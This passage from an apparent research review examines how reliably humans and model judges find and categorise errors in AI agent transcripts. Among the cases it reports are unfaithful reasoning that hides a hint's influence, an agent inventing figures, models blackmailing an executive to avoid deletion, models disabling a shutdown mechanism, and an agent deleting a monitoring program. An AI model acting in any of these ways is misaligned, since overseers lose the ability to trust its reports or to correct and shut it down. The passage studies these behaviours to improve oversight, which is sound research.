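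Finding the first mistake in a long agent run remains difficult. Rahman and colleagues built a benchmark called Traverse from 1,423 runs in software repair, computer use and biological data analysis, with the first mistake in each failed run marked by hand. They tested six judges, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which already have successors. The best score for naming the exact step was 26.8% on software and 32.3% on computer use. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.2% on software, partly because it did not label about two-thirds of the failed runs as failures. On the much shorter biology runs, GPT-5.5 found the first mistake 63.2% of the time.

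The judges often came close to the right step. On software, GPT-5.5 named the exact step 21.9% of the time and came within three steps 48.7% of the time. That would help a person debugging the run by narrowing the search to a few steps. A monitor that intervenes while the agent is working has less room for error, because a warning after the mistake may come too late. The method in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) came within five steps of the critical error in 72.8% of cases, but only 50.2% of its guesses were exact or up to three steps early.

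A guess that falls close to the faulty step but misses it is also less useful for classifying the error. In the invented prescription example, a guess one step too late would identify the second agent's approval as the error, and the rater would record an incomplete check rather than a dropped constraint.

Special training helps models locate the faulty step. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on transcripts with every step labelled right or wrong. It located first mistakes better than the much larger general-purpose judges, including in biology, which was not in its training data. This skill does not always carry over to new systems. The trained locator in *RecordRoute* (2026) found the exact step in 82% of runs from unfamiliar task collections, but in only 49.0% when the software running the agents was unfamiliar, slightly below the 49.4% it would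 have scored by always naming the last step.

### How well people agree on the step

People do considerably better than the judges, though they are far from unanimous. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three annotators with software backgrounds each examine 536 failed runs of web tasks and look for the earliest step where the transcript supported intervening. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of cases, and at least two did in 95.9%.

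This is good agreement for a choice among so many steps, though the annotators had practised on examples and followed the same written guidance on which step to select.

The results for other targets are similar. Two annotators looking for the first mistake in Rahman and colleagues' transcripts reached a kappa of 0.73. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who had to decide when failure became inevitable, reached 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The second figure may be lower because those annotators had to consider what could still have happened as well as what did. But the transcripts also differed, so this may not be the reason.

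People may agree much less about errors that nobody has pointed out to them. In *MASIF*, two people reviewed 73 errors that a model had flagged, and both accepted 64 of them. They also found 21 errors that the model had missed, but only five of those were found by both people.

Even experts can apply a rule inconsistently within one transcript. Madvil and colleagues describe a *TRAIL* transcript in which an agent kept sending a malformed command to a page-scrolling tool. The annotators placed the error at the tool's step the first two times and at the model's step the next two, although the cause was the same. A judge that always placed it at the model's step would be marked wrong on two of the four.

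Benchmarks may also make the task look easier than it is, because their creators tend to remove unclear cases that an overseer would still have to handle. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 1,890 of 2,790 transcripts, then kept 1,000 in which the error had clear boundaries and the transcript contained the evidence. Rahman and colleagues discarded the few runs on which their annotators could not agree.

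### Length, recoveries and multiple errors

Longer transcripts are harder partly because there are more steps to choose from, and some are too long to fit into a model's input. Madvil and colleagues had to leave out 22.6% of the software transcripts when GPT-5.4 read them whole. Judging one step at a time avoids the input limit but can miss patterns across steps. In one of their examples, an agent failed to find some figures in a YouTube video and made them up. Step-by-step judging detected the invented figures and a badly formed command, but missed the poor searching and the repeated failed attempts, which were apparent only from the whole run.

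Agents also recover from many of their errors. Huang and colleagues used a model judge to look for "implicit failures", local errors that do not by themselves decide the outcome. In 1,828 runs by teams of agents, they found such errors in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. In one case, an agent's algebra led to an impossible equation. The agent wrote a program instead and got the right answer without returning to the faulty algebra.

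Agents corrected 20.3% of these errors themselves and worked around another 14.3%. A supervising agent or a teammate dealt with 11.2%, and 17.6% carried over into later work without being repaired. Most of the rest were trivial. These shares are approximate, because when three other models checked a sample of the errors that the main judge had flagged, about 31% were not confirmed by at least two of them. Still, a monitor that raised an alarm at every local error would probably interrupt a large share of the runs that would have succeeded.

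The hardest transcripts contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one marked error in 81% of the *TRAIL* transcripts they examined. Often one error leads to another. Rahman and colleagues found that a software agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. A judge may then have to trace a long series of bad steps back to the one that started it. But in about 43% of failed runs, Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point, because the failure built up gradually through several weak decisions. A rater could describe the overall pattern in such a run, but would have no single step to classify.

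## Do independent raters put a failure in the same category?

Two raters who look at the same step of a transcript can disagree about what kind of error it contains. Studies of model failures report kappas from about 0.1 to almost 0.9. The most useful evidence on why kappas vary so much comes from Beesetty, who set out to measure one category of reasoning error but ended up investigating how it was measured.

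The category was Compositional Collapse, in which a model identifies a required part of a problem and then drops or misapplies it, as in the dosing failure. Twelve models solved school-level maths word problems in eleven languages. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, graded 2,316 of their answers and marked 1,546 wrong. The judge looked for evidence of Collapse and, separately, of Reasoning Drift, in which the early steps are right but a later one introduces an error that spreads through the rest. A third category covered broken output formats in one set of problems, and a fourth covered all other failures.

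### One failure, two categories

The judge found evidence for more than one category in 50.1% of the failures, nearly always Collapse and Drift. The dosing failure, for example, is a case of Collapse, but it looks a lot like Drift because its early steps were right and a later one was wrong.

Beesetty wanted a single label for each failure, so a program tested the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. It tested for Collapse first, and Collapse was the most common category in all twelve models. When the program tested for Drift first, Drift became the most common in eleven of them. Across all possible orders, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. About 26% of failures had evidence of Collapse alone and another 50% had evidence of both Collapse and another category, so the order determined how the program labeled that second group.

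The order in which categories are tested can reverse a comparison between two models. When Collapse is tested first, it accounts for 90.2% of failures by Neural-Chat-7b, a small model that got almost everything wrong, and 62.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's. When Drift is tested first, Collapse's share falls to 26% or less for Neural-Chat-7b but only to 51.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Of Neural-Chat-7b's failures, 72.3% fit two categories, compared with 10.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Claude Sonnet 5 was grading its own work, which may have made its failures seem to fit only one category more often than they did.

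Counting every category that applies removes the effect of order. Counted this way, between 50.0% and 90.2% of each model's failures had some evidence of Collapse, though these figures still depend on whether the judge's evidence was sound.

### Agreement on the answer, disagreement on the reason

Native speakers, one for each language, reviewed 179 of the transcripts. They saw the question, the reference answer and the model's working, but not the category name or the judge's verdict. Their verdicts on whether the final answer was right agreed with the judge's, with a kappa of 0.932.

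The reviewers considered 142 of the answers wrong. For each of these, they said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

| | Reviewer: Collapse | Reviewer: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: not Collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 transcripts, or 50.7%. The judge chose Collapse 66.2% of the time and the reviewers 36.6%, so the probability of agreeing by chance was 0.662 × 0.366 + 0.338 × 0.634, or about 0.457. Kappa is (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or 0.093 when calculated from the unrounded values.

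The raw agreement is also poor, so this low kappa is not caused by one very common label, unlike the low kappa for the dogs' eye examinations. AC1, the alternative to kappa, is only 0.015.

The disagreements were also lopsided, with 56 transcripts where only the judge reported Collapse and 14 where only the reviewers did. Overall, the judge reported it 1.81 times as often as the reviewers.

### The same judge with different instructions

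Despite these results, the category does not seem too vague to use, because people applied it fairly consistently with only a short definition and one example. Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language rate the same 142 transcripts without seeing the first reviewer's answers. The second group marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups had a kappa of 0.659 with each other, while neither had a kappa above 0.094 with the judge.

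Two other models given the judge's prompt agreed with the reviewers no better than the judge did. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had an agreement score of at most 0.090 with either group of reviewers but 0.333 with Claude Sonnet 5. Checking the judge only against another model would have made its labels seem more reliable than they were.

Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the reviewers' instructions, word for word. Its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the same 106 transcripts, and its kappa with the first group reached 0.537, so the original prompt had caused most of its disagreement with the reviewers. Its agreement with its own earlier labels was only 0.197.

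The two sets of instructions differed in at least four ways:

- The judge's definition covered parts of a problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the reviewers' definition covered only parts it had noticed.
- The judge had to look for evidence of every category in every transcript, which may have encouraged it to find some. The reviewers answered one yes-or-no question, and only about wrong answers.
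- The reviewers had an example and the judge did not.
- The prompt told the judge to grade against the reference answer.

The rerun changed all of these at once, so it does not show which mattered most. The example may have had a large effect. It described a model that calculated a quantity and then left it out of the final step. Because that case is unusually clear, it may have led everyone who read it to apply the category narrowly. If so, another team could use the same definition with a different example and count different failures.

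### A reasoning failure that was a translation error

Beesetty compared the results by language and found that almost all of the judge's excess Collapse labels came from Telugu, Swahili and Bengali. Bengali and Telugu appeared only in two very similar problems about puppies, and reading them revealed a mistake in the test.

In the English version, a man named Ibrahim has dogs with "13 puppies with spots" each. All 702 of his puppies therefore count as spotted, and the correct answer is 89% (801 of 900 puppies). The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots". A model that read them correctly would count only 99 spotted puppies and answer 11%, which the benchmark would mark wrong. All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages.

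The judge labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese transcripts as Collapse. The first group of reviewers gave that label to four and the second group to eight. One reviewer in the second group noted, without being asked, that the model had treated Ibrahim's puppies as unspotted because the question did not mention spots.

With the puppy problems excluded in every language, the judge reported Collapse 1.17 times as often as the reviewers, down from 1.81, but kappa rose only to 0.180. The faulty translations therefore explain much of the judge's over-reporting, but not most of its disagreement with the reviewers about individual transcripts.

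The same confusion could arise outside a maths test. If a hospital gave an agent a reference sheet that lacked the current dose limit, a judge that had the limit from another source might wrongly classify the failure as the agent leaving it out.

### Four checks

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares models by how often they fail in a particular way:

1. Change the order in which the categories are tested and see whether the most common one changes.
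2. Report how many failures fit more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample that includes the difficult cases. In an early sample from six languages, the judge and the reviewers reported Collapse at nearly the same rate (62.1% and 58.6%), but those were the languages in which the models did best.
4. If the judge uses a label much more often than people do, read the items responsible before reporting the gap as a property of the judge.

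The first two take almost no effort. For the third, it is worth having two people label each transcript, because one set of human labels could not have shown whether the problem was with the category or the judge.

Beesetty tested only one category and one original prompt, on school maths problems with just eight distinct structures. Only one person reviewed each language per round (Beesetty reviewed the Telugu transcripts in the first round), so an unusually strict or lenient reviewer could explain some of the differences between languages. It is unclear how well the figures would apply to an agent's transcript with hundreds of steps.

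### Agreement on agent transcripts

On longer transcripts, people seem to agree about as well as Beesetty's reviewers did. Luan and colleagues also had their three annotators choose a main category for each of the 536 failed web tasks. The four categories, adapted from MAST, were violating a constraint, repeating steps or stalling, leaving a technical problem unresolved, and acting inconsistently with a plan or its results. The annotators' kappa was 0.62.

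Agreement also varied by category. Kappa for whether a category was present at all was about 0.7 for three categories but only 0.37 for repeating or stalling. An agent that retries a failed search may be making a sensible second attempt or wasting time. Under the guidelines, repetition is a failure only once it is clear from the transcript that the current plan cannot succeed, and people can disagree about when that happens.

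The annotators could also mark every category that applied, and the final labels average 2.77 of the four categories per failure, so a single main category leaves out most of the description. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) uses MAST to study teams in which a cheaper model can consult a stronger one. Its judge recorded both a primary failure and all the others present, so readers can compare the two counts, although the paper's main comparisons use the primary label.

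A fourth annotator decided Luan and colleagues' final labels after reading those of the other three. In 100 of the 536 cases, the final combination of categories and faulty step matched none of the original three. The fourth annotator also removed the constraint label from 16 failures where all three had applied it.

The main categories show the scale of these changes more clearly. The first three annotators agreed on them 90% of the time. Raw agreement that high gives a kappa of 0.62 only if they put more than 80% of failures in one category, but no category has more than 38% in the final labels. The published labels therefore depend heavily on one person's judgement, and the kappa of 0.62 is a poor guide to their reliability.

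Asking separate yes-or-no questions does not guarantee good agreement either. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that each saw half of a puzzle. Four experts with a shared guideline answered four questions about each of 100 transcripts, such as whether either agent had asked its partner for a specific fact. The experts' kappas ranged from 0.40 to 0.69. A model judge's kappa with the experts' majority label was 0.67 to 0.73 on three of the questions, but 0.51 on whether the agent receiving an answer had reworked it before accepting it. That question may be harder partly because an agent can write "I checked this and it is correct" without showing any work.

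Studies that allow several labels per failure often measure agreement without correcting for chance. Pitre and colleagues also had their annotators label the 200 failed debates using the taxonomy. The Jaccard index for the overlap between their labels was 0.82 for the six broad categories and 0.73 for the finer ones. These scores are hard to compare with a kappa, which corrects for chance, because some labels applied to most of the debates. Nearly all the debates involved a failure to recover from an error, and 83.4% involved a problem with how the group reached consensus. Two annotators who gave every debate those two labels, without reading any of them, would have a Jaccard index of 1.

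### Judges that disagree

*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave three model judges the same final responses, correct answers and list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a run had succeeded, but they disagreed considerably about the type of failure.

In one case, a system apologised and said its tools could not determine which country a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly came from. GPT-OSS-120B labelled this an "empty prediction" and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled it a "wrong fact/entity". Neither label fits well, since the response was not empty and did not name a wrong country. The list had no separate category for refusals, so each judge had to choose another category.

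Whether raters agree affects how far one can trust a profile of a model's typical failures. Ma and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to abstain, while GPT-4o-mini tended to give confident wrong facts. Those profiles came from a single judge, GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the models tested. A judge that classified abstentions as wrong facts would have made the two models look more alike.

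The judges also lacked information about how each run ended. If a system found the right answer but kept reviewing it until time ran out, a judge that saw the answer in the history could call the run a success. A record of the timeout would help prevent this mistake much more than better definitions would.

### Discussion and written definitions

Discussion can greatly increase agreement between raters. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a tool that estimates how much each word of a prompt pushed a model towards a wrong output. Two annotators then classified the failures by whether the model had given relevant words too little weight, irrelevant words too much, or both.

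Before discussing the categories, the annotators agreed on 38.9%, 40.0% and 58.3% of cases from three benchmarks. With three equally common labels, they would have agreed on 33% by chance. After the discussion, agreement on the third benchmark, a set of programming problems, rose to 83.3%. The annotators also judged whether the tool had revealed any reason for the failure, and their agreement on that question rose from 47.4% to 88.2% on the same benchmark.

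Each comparison included only 12 to 34 cases from that benchmark, so the increase from 58.3% to 83.3% could partly be luck. The later cases do appear to be new, because the 19 cases before the discussion and the 34 after it add up to the benchmark's 53 usable failures. If so, the annotators had learned to apply the categories in the same way, beyond just settling their earlier disputes.

However, the written definitions may not include what the raters learned. Two people who spend an afternoon on difficult cases can develop habits they never write down, such as always choosing "both" when in doubt. They will then agree with each other, but an overseer at another organisation with only the document will not know about the habit.

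The table separates the results by what the raters had to work with.

| Study | What the raters shared | What they decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beesetty, two groups of reviewers | A short definition and one example | One yes-or-no question | Kappa 0.66 |
| Beesetty, reviewers and original judge | Similar definitions, different instructions | The same question | Kappa 0.09 |
| Sun and colleagues | A written guideline | Four yes-or-no questions | Kappa 0.40–0.69 |
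| Luan and colleagues | A guideline and practice on labelled examples | Main category out of four | Kappa 0.62 |
| Tan and colleagues, before discussion | A written protocol | One of three patterns | 39–58% raw |
| Tan and colleagues, after discussion | The protocol and a discussion | One of three patterns | 83% raw |

MAST's kappa of 0.88 belongs with the last row because its three annotators had rewritten the definitions together, and AdaMAST's acceptance test also lets its model annotators discuss their choices. For people who have only the text, a kappa of 0.4 to 0.7 seems more realistic with a small number of categories. It could be much lower with a long list, as it was when O'Connor's aviators used 147 codes.

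A developer can test the written definitions by giving them to people who had no part in the discussions. A model judge can provide an inexpensive first test, because its only information about the annotators' habits comes from the instructions. If its labels differ from theirs, the instructions may be missing something. Worked examples seem to supply some of it, as they did for the MAST judge.

### When unreliable labels still give usable totals

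An overseer may not need every label to be right. For example, deciding whether dropped constraints are common enough to justify a new check requires only a reasonably accurate count, and raters can produce similar counts while disagreeing about individual cases.

This happens when the disagreements cancel out. Beesetty's two groups of reviewers disagreed on 20 of 121 transcripts. The first group alone saw Collapse in nine of these and the second group alone saw it in the other 11, so their totals differed by only two transcripts, or 1.7 percentage points. The original judge's disagreements with the first group did not cancel out, and their totals differed by (56 − 14) / 142, or about 30 percentage points.

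Even a biased total can be good enough for comparing models if the bias is the same for each of them. The share of failures that a judge reports is:

reported share = hit rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose a judge detects 70% of dropped constraints and wrongly applies that label to 20% of other failures. If dropped constraints make up 40% of one model's failures and 20% of another's, the judge will label 40% and 30% of their failures as dropped constraints. These figures understate the difference but rank the models correctly. If the second model writes confusing transcripts that raise the judge's false-alarm rate for that model to 40%, its reported share becomes 46%, which is higher than the first model's even though its true share is half as large.

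Unequal error rates of this kind are plausible. In Beesetty's sample, the judge over-reported Collapse by a factor of 4.18 on the puppy problems and 1.17 on the rest. The sample was too small to show whether such differences changed the ranking of the twelve models.

Totals are least reliable for rare failures. With the same hit rate of 70% and false-alarm rate of 20%, a failure that makes up 1% of the true total would be reported as 20.5%. If its true share doubled to 2%, the reported figure would rise only to 21%, and an overseer would probably miss the change.

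An overseer can estimate the hit and false-alarm rates by having people label a sample from each model, then use the formula to correct the totals. This does not correct individual labels, so an engineer who wants to fix a particular failure still has to read the transcript.

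## Do the categories name causes, or only what a transcript shows?

Two raters can agree that a model dropped a constraint without knowing why it did. An investigator who calls a nurse's error a slip conveys more, because the term comes from a theory of attention. It implies that the nurse knew the right dose and that a course on dose limits would not help. CREAM, which separates an error's form from its cause, also takes many of its listed causes from psychology.

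There is no comparable theory of language models, so much of the evidence on why they make errors comes from experiments. Researchers can rerun the same case with one detail changed, or alter a model's reasoning or internal activity partway through.

### Which features of human error carry over?

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that people's mistakes are fairly predictable. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of what they know, and more often when they are tired or distracted. Someone bad at calculus will often say "I don't know". Model errors, by comparison, seemed random to Schneier and Sanders. A model might be as likely to fail a calculus question as to suggest that cabbages eat goats, and would sound equally confident about both.

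Newer results support only part of this contrast. Model errors do cluster around difficult material, though much more in some models than in others. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models two sets of multiple-choice questions, one general and one on graduate-level science, and all 12 did better on the general set. OLMo-3-7B-Think's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 49.2% on the science questions, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's fell only from 91.9% to 88.9%. Errors also cluster within a run. The software agents in Rahman and colleagues' study were far more likely to take a wrong step after another wrong step.

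An error that looks random can also have a regular cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, for example as 2 to 9. The inputs were named "max" and "min", although "max" was not really a maximum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in one of 30 attempts.

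A human programmer might well be misled by the same names, and an analyst using HEART would recognise them as a poor display. Some performance-shaping factors therefore probably carry over from people to models. Others look stranger, such as the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", which in another of Karvonen and colleagues' cases caused a model to turn a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. The story remained a comedy when the request said "I love being accepted" instead.

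These cases are not a fair sample of model errors, since the researchers were looking for unexpected behaviour that they could explain. They excluded other effects of wording, such as the effect of changing a character's name from Sarah to Anna, from their evaluation because they could see no reason for them. Wording affects people too, and Schneier and Sanders point out that it can drastically change the answers to an opinion poll.

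Gemma's 26 wrong answers out of 30 also show why copies of one model can make poor checks on each other. If an overseer asked for three answers to the original question, at least two would be wrong about 95% of the time, so a majority vote would do worse than a single answer. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers. In this case, any improvement would come from the changes in wording.

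Models do not tire, so rotating them as casinos rotate dealers would not help. Long documents may affect them somewhat as distraction affects people. Schneier and Sanders note that some models recall the beginning and end of a long text better than the middle, although extra training on long texts has reduced the problem.

That kind of improvement marks a bigger difference between models and people. Most of Williams's conditions for human error were still usable after 30 years, while a model's weaknesses can change within a single training run. Tan and colleagues took instruction-following errors from an early version of one model and tested later versions on the same cases. The preference for the wrong word weakened steadily, and which parts of the prompt drove it changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 43,000-step training stage. A list of error-producing conditions for models would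 need retesting at every release.

### Does the written reasoning reveal the cause?

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. If faithfulness is low, a rater can describe the written reasoning perfectly and still miss the cause of the error.

Researchers usually test this by introducing a cause and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Young describes how Turpin and others (2023) added misleading features to prompts, such as an expert's supposed opinion or example questions whose correct answers always followed a positional pattern. These features changed the models' answers on difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

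Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic (2025) did something similar with reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and measured how often models acknowledged the hints they used. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation may still be unfaithful.

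Young extended the test to 12 openly available models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with each hint, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint was the opinion of a Stanford professor, and another was the model's own supposed answer in an earlier conversation. Written hints led models to switch to the wrong answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning in each case acknowledged depending on the hint. It did in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

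DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition has a large effect. For the hint that cited a professor's opinion, the acknowledgement rate was 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the responses, but 97.3% under a method that first searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to other judges. The hint ranked second from last for disclosure by the first measure and first by the second. Measuring faithfulness evidently has the same problem with judges as measuring error categories.

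The text an overseer can see also matters, because a rater who has only the final answers would miss most of the clues. Young searched for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

These results are a direct problem for a taxonomy. Suppose a model changes its answer because of the professor's opinion, then misstates a chemistry fact to justify the new answer. A rater who reads the justification would record a factual error. Teaching the model more chemistry might correct that statement, but the model could still change its answer to match the next supposed expert's opinion.

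The cause of an error may not appear in the transcript as a faulty step. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 questions on which a professor's hint misled a small DeepSeek model, though its reasoning never mentioned the hint. They copied the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then had the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. A rater looking for the decisive step in such a transcript would probably find only a series of steps, each slightly biased toward the hinted answer.

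### Changing one step

Planting a hint tests for a cause the researcher already has in mind. Researchers can test whether a particular written step affects the answer by changing the step and letting the model continue from there.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested three small models by introducing an error into one step of a correct answer, deleting everything after it, and having the model continue. The model could ignore the error, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B followed the error in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

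Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the maths problems but statements in the other questions, so they also made the same kind of change to easy and hard tasks. Changed numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on a difficult arithmetic task, about 16 times the rate on the school problems. The true rise may be smaller, because a model can also get a hard question wrong for unrelated reasons. In one group of cases from the harder tasks where the model seemed to have followed the planted error, human annotators decided that it had ignored the error 40% of the time.

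So on an easy problem, the line that a rater marks as the mistake may have had no effect on the answer. On a hard one, it probably matters more. Jia and Mu also found a limit to what a judge can tell from the continuation. In cases where the model had recovered, a model judge classed between 4.0% and 89.2% as ignoring the error, depending on how they worded its instructions, but two human annotators agreed on 97.4% of a sample.

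Changing the text has another weakness as evidence of cause. The model can reread the altered line and respond to the contradiction, which may not be how it used the original line. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) therefore changed the model's internal activity instead of the text. The model had to follow a chain of facts about made-up words. They ran a second version with one fact changed, recorded the activity where the model stated the corresponding step, and copied that activity into the original run. If the model used that step's content to reach its answer, the answer should change to one they could predict.

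With Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, it did so 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they copied the same activity to a random place. When they changed the text instead, the figure was 88.2%, so the usual test overstated the influence of the written steps by about 11 percentage points. The gap was widest on the shortest chains, where the reasoning would look most trustworthy.

The results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B complicate Jia and Mu's findings. The influence of its written steps fell as problems got harder, from 68.4% on chains of two facts to 29.7% on chains of six, while the larger model's figures barely changed. It is unclear whether the difference comes from the models, the tasks or the method. All of these models are far smaller than those used for long agent tasks today.

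Macar and colleagues raise a different objection, that models often ignore handwritten changes because the new sentence does not fit. They prefer resampling, in which they delete a sentence, let the model write a replacement, and compare many possible continuations. *Thought Anchors* (2025) notes that a model often replaces a deleted calculation with another sentence of the same kind, so Macar and colleagues kept deleting until the idea stopped reappearing. In tests of whether a sentence could discourage harmful actions, handwritten insertions had almost no effect, while sentences of similar meaning that the model had written itself sometimes eliminated the action.

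They applied this method to an invented scenario in which a model facing deletion can blackmail an executive over an affair. The models' reasoning contained sentences about putting their own survival first, and a rater could easily have chosen "self-preservation" as the cause. Yet removing those sentences barely changed how often four models chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. The most striking sentence in a transcript can therefore be a poor basis for a label, though this result does not rule out some influence that the models never wrote down.

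### Tracing an answer to the prompt

Another way to look for a cause is to trace the error back to the prompt, as Tan and colleagues did. They took the earliest wrong word in an answer, found a word that would have corrected the answer, and asked which words in the prompt had made the model prefer the wrong one.

In one example, the user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The very small Qwen3-0.6B was about to write a comma where "and" would have been correct. The analysis showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had done almost nothing to make a comma less likely. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the same word clearly made a comma less likely.

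Tan and colleagues found that underweighting a relevant word was the most common pattern in all four benchmarks they studied. Overweighting an irrelevant one was also common in programming and agent tasks. This distinction could improve a label like "instruction ignored", because an engineer might make a neglected instruction more prominent but delete a distracting one. "Too little weight" is more than another name for ignoring the instruction, because it leads to a prediction that someone can check. When Tan and colleagues hid the most influential words, about two on average, the model no longer preferred the error.

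The method works on only a minority of failures. It needs a single wrong word whose replacement would rescue the whole answer, and an error that builds up over several steps has no such word. Tan and colleagues found a usable word and replacement in 17.0% of agent failures, 19.6% of programming failures, 20.8% of failures to follow instructions and 40.7% of maths failures, or roughly 196 of 926 failures (21%) overall. Many of the maths errors remained unexplained even when the method could be applied. In one, the model wrote the wrong digit when raising 1.0175 to the power of 20, and no word in the prompt could account for that.

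Rewriting the prompt is cruder but applies more widely. In the method that uncovered the randomNum error, an investigating model proposes causes, makes 5 to 15 changes to the prompt, and collects 30 responses to each version. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost at about one to two dollars per investigation. They treat the measured effects as evidence, but not the explanation, which a language model wrote and which may leave out other causes.

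### Reading internal activity

Researchers can also try to read a cause from a model's internal activity without changing anything. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for this, two of which describe the activity or answer questions about it in plain language. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the behaviour in a transcript. It did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. Replacing it with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did not help.

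The tools usually picked up both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour in question, but rarely a link between them. One tool's descriptions contained an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive. They add that most of their test cases were simple errors, and that the tools might be more useful for complex behaviour such as concealment.

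Measurements of a model's internal activity can also inherit faults from the labels used to develop them. Jia and Mu trained a simple program to predict from a model's activity whether it would ignore, correct or follow a planted error. The program matched the labels 99.9% of the time when a keyword rule supplied them, but only 75.0% when a model judge did. It had largely learned the quirks of the keyword rule. When Jia and Mu pushed the activity in the direction associated with a different outcome, the outcome mostly stayed the same, so a pattern that predicts an error does not necessarily cause it.

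### What these experiments could add to a label

The dosing failure, an answer of 270 mg when the stated limit was 240 mg, could have had several causes. The invented results below show how an engineer might tell these causes apart.

| Experiment | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Move the limit from a footnote to the top of the reference sheet and repeat the request 100 times | The error becomes rare | The layout contributed, so change the sheet |
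| Change the product in the working from 270 to 250 and let the model continue | It answers 250 | The answer copies the last figure |
| Delete the final line and resample until the model writes a comparison with 240 | It then answers 240 | The model can apply the limit but had not compared the numbers, so require that step |
| Trace the preference for 270 over 240 to words in the prompt | The limit has almost no weight | The limit barely influenced the answer, so make it more prominent |
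| Search the internal activity for signs of the limit | The limit is present | The model still had the information, which is a reason to try one of the other experiments |

More than one of these could be true at once, so a label that records the experiment and its result would be more useful than one that names a single supposed mechanism. Most overseers could reasonably skip all five for a failure that a simple limit check would catch.

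### Errors and deliberate departures

Reason's category of violations, meaning deliberate departures from a rule, is the hardest to apply to a model. A patient's chart looks the same whether a nurse forgot to check the dose against the limit or chose not to, but an investigator can at least ask the nurse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a similar distinction for models. An action is a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it, and misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's intent and went ahead.

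The remedies differ a great deal. If a coding agent deletes a program that monitors it to make the system faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough. An agent that deleted the program to escape monitoring might find a way around the filter, so the developer would need stronger and more expensive controls.

Alarming behaviour has often had an innocent explanation. In one test, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, which looked like an attempt to survive. They stopped doing this when the instructions said that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. A rater who labelled the original transcripts "resisting oversight" would have described the action correctly but recommended the wrong remedy.

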